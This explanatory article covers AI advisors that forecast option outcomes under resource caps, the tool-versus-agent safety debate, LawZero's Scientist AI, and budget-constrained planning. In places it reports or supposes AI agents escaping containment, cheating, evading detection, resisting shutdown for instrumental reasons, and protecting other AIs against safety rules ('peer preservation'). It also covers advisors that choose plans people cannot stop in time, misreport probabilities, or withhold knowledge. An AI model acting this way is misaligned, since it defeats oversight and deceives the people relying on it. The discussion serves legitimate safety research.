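# AI advisors that forecast the outcomes of options within set limits instead of acting

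## What an AI advisor that does not act would do

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system whose only output is information for a person, who then decides and acts. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions itself. Developers build both from large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the same model can often serve in either role. Some advisors recommend an option, while others only forecast what would probably happen under each option that fits the user's limits.

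### One request, three answers

Suppose that at eight in the morning a traveller types, "Get me to the airport by nine, and spend at most 30 euros." An agent would open a taxi app, book a car for 28 euros and report that it is on its way. A recommending advisor would answer, "Take the train." An outcome advisor would answer that the train costs 12 euros and has an 85% chance of arriving by nine, that the taxi costs 28 euros and has a 93% chance, and that a private car service costs 45 euros, which is over the limit.

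The traveller is the decision maker, the person, company or committee that sets the limits, reads the advice and chooses. The 30 euros are a resource cap, a limit that the decision maker puts on money, time, computing or some other resource. If a plan has a fixed price above the cap, the outcome advisor can rule it out before forecasting anything. The nine o'clock deadline has to be handled differently because nobody can promise an arrival time, so the advisor forecasts whether the traveller would arrive by then. With a metered taxi the cost would be uncertain too, and "at most 30 euros" would need to be interpreted more carefully.

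"Take the train" is a recommendation, advice that names the option to choose. It is short and easy to follow, but the traveller cannot tell from it whether the train is nearly certain to arrive in time or just cheap.

### Where advising stops and acting starts

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define agents as systems that "observe their environment and act in it in order to achieve goals". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, developers build agents by connecting a language model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and users usually state the goal in ordinary language. Without the means to act, such a system is an advisor, or what the discussion forum LessWrong defines as "tool AI". Bengio and colleagues propose a particularly strict version, a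 "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and return probabilities, with no goals of its own.

The distinction between advising and acting is less clear when an advisor has to look things up. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the wider its range of possible actions and the more each action depends on the results of earlier ones. The scale runs from models that read a question and give a forecast in one step to, near the top, models that search the open web for evidence. An outcome advisor that checked this morning's rail disruptions before answering would rank some way up this scale. It would still be an advisor, because the search changes what it can report without changing the traveller's situation. Booking a taxi to find out whether a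 car is free would count as acting, even if the advisor cancelled the booking a minute later.

It also matters whether a person reads the advice before a system acts on it. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a working AI agent can consult a stronger model, which receives the task and the full record of the work so far and replies with recommended next steps. The stronger model is "read-only", meaning it runs no tools, takes no actions and does not submit the final answer. But its text goes straight into the agent's next instruction, and if it flags the work as off track just before delivery, the software allows another round of revision. Because no person reviews the advice before the agent acts on it, the two models together amount to an agent. The same is true of one use that Bengio and colleagues propose for their Scientist AI, in which it estimates the probability that another system's planned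 action will do harm, and a threshold that people set beforehand determines whether the action goes ahead.

Sometimes the only difference between an AI that advises and one that acts is what a person permits it to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants considered situations that included replying to a message, apologising, dividing $1,000 among causes, advancing candidates and removing borderline posts from a forum. For each one, they chose from the same set of AI advisors which, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, and participants never saw what any advisor would say. The questions also described an intermediate arrangement in which an advisor drafted a text that the participant would see and could edit before it was sent. A draft is still information if it waits for the person's approval, but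 sending it unless the person objects is much closer to acting.

### Options, outcomes and the numbers attached to them

An option is a plan that the decision maker could adopt, such as taking the 8:05 train. An outcome is something that may result, such as reaching the airport at 8:56. People often confuse the two, for example by treating "getting there by nine" as an option when it is an outcome that nobody can simply choose. Options also need some detail before anyone can forecast their outcomes, because "the train" could mean the 8:05 or the 8:25, which have very different chances of arriving by nine.

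The advisor's 85% summarizes an outcome distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible results of one option. It lists each result with its probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The distributions below, for the two options within the cap, are invented and simplified to a few arrival times.

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 12 euros | 28 euros |
| Possible arrivals | 8:40 (60%), 8:56 (25%), 9:20 (10%), 10:00 (5%) | 8:50 (73%), 8:58 (20%), 9:10 (7%) |
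| Probability of arriving by nine | 85% | 93% |
| Expected arrival | 8:52 | 8:53 |
| 95th percentile | 9:20 | 9:10 |

The probability of being in time is the sum of the probabilities of the arrivals before nine, which is 85% for the train (60% plus 25%) and 93% for the taxi (73% plus 20%). Xu and colleagues count both the full distribution and the probability of a single event among the forms that a forecast can take. A third form is the point forecast, which reduces the distribution to a single value. "The train gets in at 8:40" would be a fair point forecast, since that is by far the most likely arrival time, but it would leave out the 5% chance that the traveller arrives at ten.

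An advisor can account for the bad mornings by giving a percentile. The 95th percentile of the arrival time is the earliest time by which the traveller has at least a 95% chance of having arrived. That is 9:20 for the train and 9:10 for the taxi. Transport planners also use percentiles. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) illustrates its guidance on reliable travel times with a curve of trip durations that marks the mean, the 85th and 95th percentiles, and the time the trip takes in free-flowing traffic. The choice of percentile can change which option is ahead. The train still beats the taxi at the 85th percentile, 8:56 against 8:58, but is ten minutes behind at the 95th.

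The expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. In minutes after eight, the train's expected arrival is 0.60 × 40 + 0.25 × 56 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 120 = 52, and the taxi's is 53. The word "expected" can be misleading, because no train in the table arrives at 8:52. The train's expected arrival is a minute earlier than the taxi's, but the train is more than twice as likely to be late, so the averages can be correct without answering the traveller's question.

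Expected values become more useful once the traveller says how much being late would cost. If that cost is L euros, the expected cost is 12 + 0.15L for the train and 28 + 0.07L for the taxi, which are equal when L is 200. On average, the train is better for someone with a flexible ticket who would lose 50 euros (19.50 euros against 31.50), and the taxi is better for someone who would lose 600 (70 against 102). The request gave no figure for L, so the advice "take the train" depends on a guess that the traveller never sees. The outcome advisor's answer leaves the traveller to supply the figure.

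### How a language model comes to answer at all

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through the network and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, defines the penalty that training tries to shrink as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and about 3 if it was 5%. The resulting program continues text, which is different from answering questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pre-training,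 was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then rambled on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

That further training usually begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, it can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Forecasts can also be checked once the event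 has happened. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with a reward based on comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes. The choice of reward matters a lot for an advisor because people may well like an answer that turns out to be wrong.

A language model generates "85%" the same way it generates the rest of its text. If an old travel article says that trains were on time 85% of the time, pre-training scores the model on how well it predicts the figure the writer wrote, regardless of how often the trains were actually on time.

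### Four things to get right

A good outcome advisor would have to keep within the limits, forecast each option, report its probabilities honestly and make itself understood. The first three requirements mainly concern the machine, and a researcher can test them without any readers, but whether the advisor is understood depends on the people reading it.

The advisor can rule out the private car by arithmetic, since it costs 45 euros and the traveller's limit is 30. But the traveller may have forgotten to say whether the 30 euros include the bus to the station, and the advisor can't calculate what they meant. The advisor must also decide whether to mention options that exceed a limit. Leaving out the private car keeps the list shorter, but including it with its price lets the traveller decide whether to raise the limit for this trip.

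Forecasting takes knowledge, such as timetables, traffic and how often the 8:05 gets stuck outside the terminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and a made-up timetable would make every forecast based on it unreliable. The advisor needs a forecast for each option, including those that nobody will take. Its forecasts are therefore hard to grade, because a traveller who catches the train never finds out whether the taxi would have arrived in time.

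Honest reporting is separate from good forecasting. An advisor forecasts badly but honestly if it sincerely gives the train an 85% chance of arriving in time when such trains do so on only 60% of mornings. It reports dishonestly if it calculates 85% but says 70% to make the traveller more likely to take the taxi. The traveller sees only a percentage in both cases and cannot tell the two faults apart. One late train does not reveal either fault, because even an 85% forecast allows for late trains. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, takes many forecasts.

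An advisor also has to present its forecasts so that the user can take them in. *Self++* (2026), a design for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, describes an advisor that shows options side by side on a dashboard, scores them on the user's own criteria and answers "why" and "what if" questions. One of its sample messages is "skipping this meeting increases the chance of delaying Project X". This is easy to understand but leaves out the size of the increase, and a user might reasonably skip the meeting if the chance rose by two percentage points but attend if it rose by forty. The table of arrival times above includes the amounts, but a traveller carrying a suitcase may not read them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A traveller might see "train, 12 euros, 85%", accept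 it and miss the line about the taxi, even though the whole answer was accurate.

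## Does advising instead of acting make an AI safer?

The best-known case for building advisors dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints one of his complaints, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and see another. Karnofsky thought the program had no reason to trick anyone, because it was not trying to maximise any quantity.

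He described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. A programmer who can separate calculation from execution can therefore leave out the execution.

The argument that advising is safer has three premises: the worst harms come from systems that pursue goals through actions, an advisor neither acts nor has a goal, and people can inspect a forecast before anything happens. All three are roughly true of Google Maps, but they become harder to defend as the advisor becomes more capable.

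### Harm without an agent

Recent events support the view that agents are especially dangerous. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. There is also a theoretical reason for concern. The 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues argues that staying switched on and gaining control of resources help with almost any goal. So even an agent with a harmless goal may have reasons to resist the people who want to stop it.

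Removing agency mostly addresses loss of control, where the AI system itself works against people, and does much less about misuse or bad advice. People can still do a lot of damage with an AI that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that a malicious user could ask a non-agentic system to help design a bioweapon or write propaganda for particular groups of voters. Well-meaning users can also get hurt, for example when a chatbot agrees with a vulnerable person's dangerous plan. And some harms come from many people following the same advice. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that critics regularly accuse route planners of making traffic worse, notably in Los Angeles, because a route that suits each driver can slow everyone down.

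### An answer is also an action

Even a system that only gives information affects the person who reads it. Bengio and colleagues call the range of actions open to a system its "affordances". In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, has none, while an AI confined to a computer with no network connection still has some because it can influence its operators. By that measure, an advisor to a head of government could have larger affordances than an agent that books taxis.

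Whether an advisor would use that influence against its reader depends on how it selects its answers. This was the central argument in the reply to Karnofsky by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. He argued that a program told to "describe the consequences to the user" needs an exact criterion for preferring one description to another, even though the instruction sounds harmless in English. A program that scores descriptions by how closely the user's beliefs come to match reality is searching for text that has a particular effect on a mind. If it scores them by how well things turn out, a false description may score higher than a true one.

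Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, as requested, and the forecast proves accurate.

The forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* offers one defence, that a proper tool would separate choosing the answer from choosing how to present it, so no part of the program would pick words for their effect. That seems right for an advisor that calculates an 85% chance for the train and prints it. It helps less with Karnofsky's own two-step program, because the calculation still searches for the action that scores highest.

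In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong shows what such a search might favour. An agent could start at once on a plan that begins with killing Abdul and then Beatrice. A tool would not propose that plan, because people would stop after a murder or two and the plan would fail. A plan scores well if people will not want to stop it until it is too late, and this can happen even if the program has no wish to deceive anyone. *Tools want to become agents* adds a related worry about plans that must stay within a person's money, energy and other resources. The AI itself may be that person's most effective resource, so the best plan could well involve giving it more to do.

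An outcome advisor avoids much of this if people supply the options and it only forecasts the results. In the airport example, though, the advisor came up with the train and the taxi itself. That is harmless enough, but an advisor that invented elaborate plans for a government would be doing the kind of search that worries Armstrong.

Karnofsky's claim that a tool has nothing to maximise also fits Google Maps better than a chatbot trained on people's approval. Such training favours whatever habits earn approval, and nobody specifies what those habits are, though this doesn't prove that the finished model has a goal of its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intended.

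### What a person can check

Inspection works well for the trip to the airport because the traveller can look up the fare and the timetable in a minute. Armstrong considers a larger goal, such as ending human suffering. The steps would probably look like "implement this algorithm, fund that research lab, send this email to this politician", and readers would depend on the AI's summary to learn where they led. Asking for several summaries and picking the best one wouldn't help, because readers wouldn't know what the summaries were describing.

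Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It could recommend a move, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that developers could make the AI's reasoning readable, or have simpler AIs monitor the more complex ones. Another doubted this, noting that even with some spam filters, people fully understand the learning method but cannot make sense of the rule it produces. Large language models have the same problem on a far larger scale.

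Someone who cannot follow the reasoning behind a forecast can still check the advisor's calibration. But checking calibration requires many similar cases and results that arrive reasonably soon, and a government deciding whether to start a war has neither. People may also stop checking. Gwern expects them to check a tool less the more they trust it, and compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the ability to notice mistakes.

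A person who reads a forecast at least gets a pause before anything happens, which may matter a lot if the decision is irreversible.

### Why people build agents anyway

Waiting for a person to act also slows the process. Gwern bases an economic argument on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half of the delay in each decision, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, a crippling limit in that business.

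Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally give advice, because most software seemed to work that way. Yudkowsky replied that people mainly notice the software that communicates with them. Cars apply stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and factory robots move parts themselves instead of displaying movements for a worker to copy.

Gwern also tells the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A human decision maker can thus go from improving play to introducing errors, at least in a game with a fixed goal and a clear winner.

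Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also match any tool by declining to act. This is a good argument for letting an advisor search and calculate, but a weaker one for letting it take actions such as booking a taxi. It also doesn't show that agents are safe, since it assumes they have learned when to do nothing.

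Progress on practical tasks has gone largely as Gwern predicted. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A client who insisted on advice alone gave up almost nothing in 2025, but a year later would be turning down acceptable work on about two in five of these projects.

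These figures do not show that agents beat advisors, because the index has no comparison group of freelancers who worked with an AI advisor. Clients can also reject a finished project, which is impossible with a surgical operation. But AI companies do face commercial pressure to build agents. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that they are making their systems more agentic because users want it. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination could stop this.

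### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build an advisor without goals comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible. According to the 2025 proposal, removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control, and limiting two adds a margin of safety.

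A system is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that artificially gives one category twice the weight of another is also goal-directed, but a classifier that learns only to match its observations is not.

The central component is a predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. Because the system doesn't choose any words, a number gives it much less room to influence the reader than a paragraph would.

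#### Separating facts from what people say

People write to persuade and flatter as well as to inform, and LawZero's researchers worry that a language model picks up human drives from this writing during pre-training. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs even though this doesn't help achieve the user's goal.

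LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which transforms the training text so that every record is one of two types. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, an old article about punctual trains would become something like "A travel magazine stated in 2014 that airport trains were on time 85% of the time", which is true even if the magazine was wrong.

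The predictor has to estimate how punctual the trains really were as a separate statement. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the system to consider whether a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made it. They expect this to favour real understanding over imitation, because one fact about the railway can explain the article, the passengers' complaints and the delay statistics together, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing. They describe what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it, which leaves a great deal of work because so much of the internet would need sorting.

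#### The estimator and the generator

LawZero summarises the design as a neutral estimator (the predictor) that checks the output of a generator. In the 2026 paper, the generator is called the Explainer. It produces statements that might be relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

For a question about the 8:05 train, the Explainer might propose "a signal fault has closed one of the tracks". Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 10%, and gives the train a 40% chance of arriving by nine with the fault and a 90% chance without it. The forecast is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85. The system can show the user the possible signal fault along with the 85%. The Explainer can propose odd ideas because the predictor assigns their probabilities.

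#### Consequence invariance

Even with contextualization, a predictor could still steer events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. Consequence invariance is a condition on training that removes the reward for this behaviour. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause once people receive them. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its score depends only on how closely its probabilities match what those records support.

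This condition rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward depends on how people react to an answer. It also rules out releasing several versions of an advisor and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, since a version could do well by influencing events. Training on questions that have already resolved could satisfy the condition, because a forecast can't change a past result. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers when asked, as long as its training doesn't favour some consequences over others.

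If customers disliked a commercial predictor's honest answers, its developer might replace it with one they liked better. Deployment would then influence the choice of predictor. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but a company seems unlikely to follow that rule for long.

The 2026 paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally probable given the past, exchanging them must not change how training treats a predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor, a Bayesian posterior, has this symmetry. A Bayesian posterior is the probabilities that result from updating initial beliefs on all the data. Exchanging two such futures changes neither the initial beliefs nor the data, so the probabilities stay the same.

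In one example, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with the symmetry cannot push the counter towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 must have a mirror image towards −5. It could still push the counter towards 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore gives no protection against a goal that is its own mirror image.

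### What the 2026 paper proves

A real predictor will only approximate the ideal, so the paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous one. The designers specify a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. Before the system releases any answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of that event with and without the answer. If answering would add too much risk, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the system doesn't answer.

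The paper measures added risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A rise in probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, instead of a system that never answers, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit the designers set.

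The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof takes a few lines because it only adds up the bands. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part.

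Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot with 100 users, who each have 100 exchanges where a wrong safety judgement would matter. If 1% of predictors make any particular dangerous error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C is small because, under consequence invariance, training gets no signal that would lead it towards these rare predictors.

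The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the figure makes the conclusion look safer than it is, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly learned that gradual encouragement is harmless might make all 10,000 errors from that one mistake. The share of dangerous predictors could then be closer to 1% than to the tiny number above. Bengio and colleagues expect such a mistaken belief to clash with other evidence and increase the training loss. They also concede that dangerous predictors would be more common if the relevant errors had little effect on the loss. The size of that effect in real networks cannot be determined from the mathematics.

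Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

The guarantee also measures danger against the ideal predictor's beliefs, so it does not protect against hazards that the training data fail to reveal. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, rigged training data, or interactions between predictors. It also treats withholding a forecast as safe, which may be wrong when a doctor needs one urgently.

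### Turning the predictor back into an agent

Even a perfectly safe predictor could become part of an agent. The 2025 proposal describes how someone could do this by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out each answer and feeding the results back in. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out such use. It proposes putting any agency into ordinary software around the predictor, where people can read and audit the rules.

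Bengio's plans now go beyond a pure advisor. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview recorded that April, reports that Bengio believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If so, this would answer much of Gwern's economic objection, because customers could have their agents. But the 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Such an agent would pursue goals through actions, so its safety would depend on the guardrail and on an adequate description of the harms to avoid, and could no longer rest on the absence of goals.

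*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and that LawZero's method has practical and theoretical weaknesses. Wiblin mentions the concern that leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late. Cost is a particular concern because LawZero's full design does not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues reply that the design could in principle use the same kinds of network, the same data and the same computing power as an ordinary model without losing predictive ability, but they have not tested this.

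Another problem is getting a model to report what it has worked out internally, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio accepts that the predictor might withhold knowledge but argues that it would not lie. If the predictor withholds what it knows about a hazard and reports uncertainty, a guardrail with a cautious threshold can still block the action, but a confident false reassurance would let it through. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution. A goal-seeking process could still exist inside the network without appearing in the Explainer's text, and the paper relies on its argument that dangerous predictors are rare. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and would add independent verification and operational controls.

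The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Some of its authors have published experimental work, but the example it cites is more about the problem than the remedy. *Language models recognize dropout and gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes models detecting disturbances to their internal signals, an ability that might help a model detect that it is in training.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a test that would take fewer resources than building the whole system. Researchers could take an existing language model, train it further on contextualized data with the new objective, and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. They could also check whether its probabilities stay the same when someone rephrases or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes "the trains are punctual" from "the railway company said the trains are punctual". A model that gave both statements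 the same probability would not have learned the distinction the design depends on.

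## What it means to plan within a resource cap

LawZero's predictor takes one statement and returns one probability. A decision maker with a budget needs many of these probabilities to cover the possible results of every plan that fits the budget. Someone also has to define what counts as fitting the budget, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance how much of it a plan will use.

### The question and its answer

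The question has three inputs: the evidence x (case counts, prices and whatever else people know today), the set of options *A*, and the cap c. The advisor first works out the feasible set, *A*(c), which contains the options that keep to the cap. It then returns

P(y | x, someone carries out a) for every option a in *A*(c),

where y is a possible result, such as a number of infections. This is an interventional forecast, about deliberately carrying out an option, and it can differ from a forecast based on cases where others happened to do so. For every option outside the feasible set, the advisor gives the reason for leaving it out.

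A system can instead be asked to maximize U, a utility function that scores every result y. It then looks for the option a with the highest expected score, E[U(y) | x, someone carries out a]. Someone must decide beforehand how many dollars an avoided infection is worth. Adding a resource cap shrinks the set of options the system searches, but the system still returns a single plan and still ignores anything U leaves out.

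An advisor can answer the feasible-set question without a utility function U, but the decision maker then has more to read. The contrast is weaker if the advisor also invents the options, and Armstrong's worry about search then applies again.

### An outbreak and 400,000 dollars

Suppose a city's health office has $400,000 to limit an outbreak. It could hire contact tracers (plan A), vaccinate the whole district (plan B), or pay for a telephone line and public advice (plan C).

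| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost (dollars) | 250,000 | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| 95th percentile of cost | 430,000 | no estimate | 150,000 |
| Infections, 10th percentile | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Infections, 50th percentile | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Infections, 90th percentile | 260 | 110 | 700 |

Plan C has a one in ten chance of ending with more than 700 infections, while plan A has the same chance of ending with more than 260. But if things go well, C does slightly better than A, with a 10th percentile of 30 infections compared with 40.

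Whether the office may choose plan A depends on how it reads "at most 400,000 dollars". If the cap applies to the mean cost, A and C are feasible and B is not. This reading suits an organisation that runs many similar programmes, where overruns and savings roughly cancel out, better than an office facing one outbreak. It also allows the office to draw lots, adopting B with probability 58% and C with probability 42%. The mean cost would be 0.58 × 600,000 + 0.42 × 120,000, or about 398,000 dollars, which is under the cap even though the office would more likely than not adopt B, whose own mean cost is over it.

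If the office instead accepts at most a 5% chance of overspending, the advisor has to compare the 95th percentile of cost with the cap. Only C meets this limit. A narrowly fails, with about a 7% chance of exceeding 400,000 if its costs follow a lognormal curve (a hump with a long tail on the expensive side) that fits the two figures in the table. The advisor should include that figure in its reason for excluding A, because an official might well accept a 7% risk on learning that C has a one-in-ten chance of more than 700 infections.

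The office could also enforce the cap by stopping all payments at 400,000. Every plan, including B, would then stay within the cap, but A and B would no longer be the plans in the table. B would become a vaccination campaign that probably runs out of money partway through. A would become contact tracing that stops early in about 7% of cases, and the advisor would have to forecast this version separately. If those cases are the ones that already had more than 260 infections, stopping early would make the worst outbreaks worse without changing any of A's three percentiles. An advisor that reported only those percentiles would miss the effect.

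Halting an agent at its budget can also be inexact. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI chip design, checks an agent's spending only between steps, so one long step can exceed the budget before the next check. Similarly, a health office that checks its accounts once a month can overspend between checks.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) covers two stricter constraints as well as the cap on expected cost. An "almost sure" constraint requires the total to stay within the budget in every outcome that has any chance of happening. Plan C might fail this constraint, since a 95th percentile of 150,000 doesn't limit the cost of the most expensive 5% of cases. An "anytime" constraint applies to the running total at each moment. If the office pays out 450,000 and the ministry refunds 100,000 in December, the final cost is within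 the cap, but the office has still broken the anytime constraint because the account was overdrawn in the autumn.

### Costs that rise together

A plan's cost usually has several parts. For contact tracing they might be tests, overtime and hotel rooms for people in isolation, and a bad outbreak makes all of them more expensive at once. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, studied this in travel planning, with separate programs for the itinerary, the budget and the packing. They write the cap as

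Pr(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K ≤ B) ≥ α

Here B is the budget, the c's are the uncertain costs of the K parts, and α is the required probability that the total stays within the budget, set at 90%. Adding up a cautious estimate for each part is too strict. It produced a plan for only 30% of requests, while a single bound on the total produced one for 60%. Treating the parts as independent is too lax, because it ignores the days when all the costs are high. A separate simulation rejected 92% of the plans that this method accepted.

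A subtler error comes from choosing among plans by simulation. Each plan's simulated costs come out slightly too low or too high by chance, and the plan that looks best within the budget is often one whose costs came out too low. In Dev and colleagues' system, 22% of the plans chosen this way broke the 90% rule in a fresh simulation. Among plans within half a percent of the cap, 81% broke it. Testing each plan on 2,000 new scenarios before releasing it removed these failures without rejecting any valid plans.

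Testing plans on fresh scenarios, however many, can't reveal an error in the cost model that generates them. When real costs spread 25% more widely than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the released plans still met the 90% rule. That figure overstates the damage, because a plan with an 11% chance of overspending counts as a failure just as much as one with a 60% chance. But "95% likely to stay within 400,000" can still be wrong for every plan on the list.

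### What a higher cap would buy

Under the 5% rule, plan A becomes feasible once the cap reaches 430,000 dollars. Raising the cap by 30,000 would therefore let the office cut the median number of infections from 140 to 90 and the 90th percentile from 700 to 260. Mean spending would rise by more than the cap does, increasing by 130,000 dollars, from 120,000 under plan C to 250,000 under plan A.

Plan B needs a cap of 600,000 under the mean reading and would lower the median from 90 to 50. The advisor's answer should also say that the cap B would need under the 5% rule is unknown until someone estimates the 95th percentile of B's cost.

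Dev and colleagues built this kind of reply into their travel planner. When no plan fits, the system looks separately for the smallest increase in budget, the smallest cut in trip length and the nearest month that would allow one, and it checks each change by producing a plan. When the budget was 5% below the minimum, the system offered all three kinds of change in 56% of its replies. At 30% below, it could offer only a budget increase in 67% of them, typically of 43%. A health office could get similar answers about opening hours or the size of the district, which may be easier to change than the budget.

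### Limits on the plan, the search and the side effects

A cap such as "use at most 400,000 dollars" limits what the plan can spend. A user can also limit the advisor's own search, meaning the computing, time and paid data that go into the answer. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal budget" for an AI agent's computing and "external budget" for the money, time and stock that its actions commit. The two are almost unrelated in size. For example, a search that uses two dollars of computing might produce a plan that shuts down a city.

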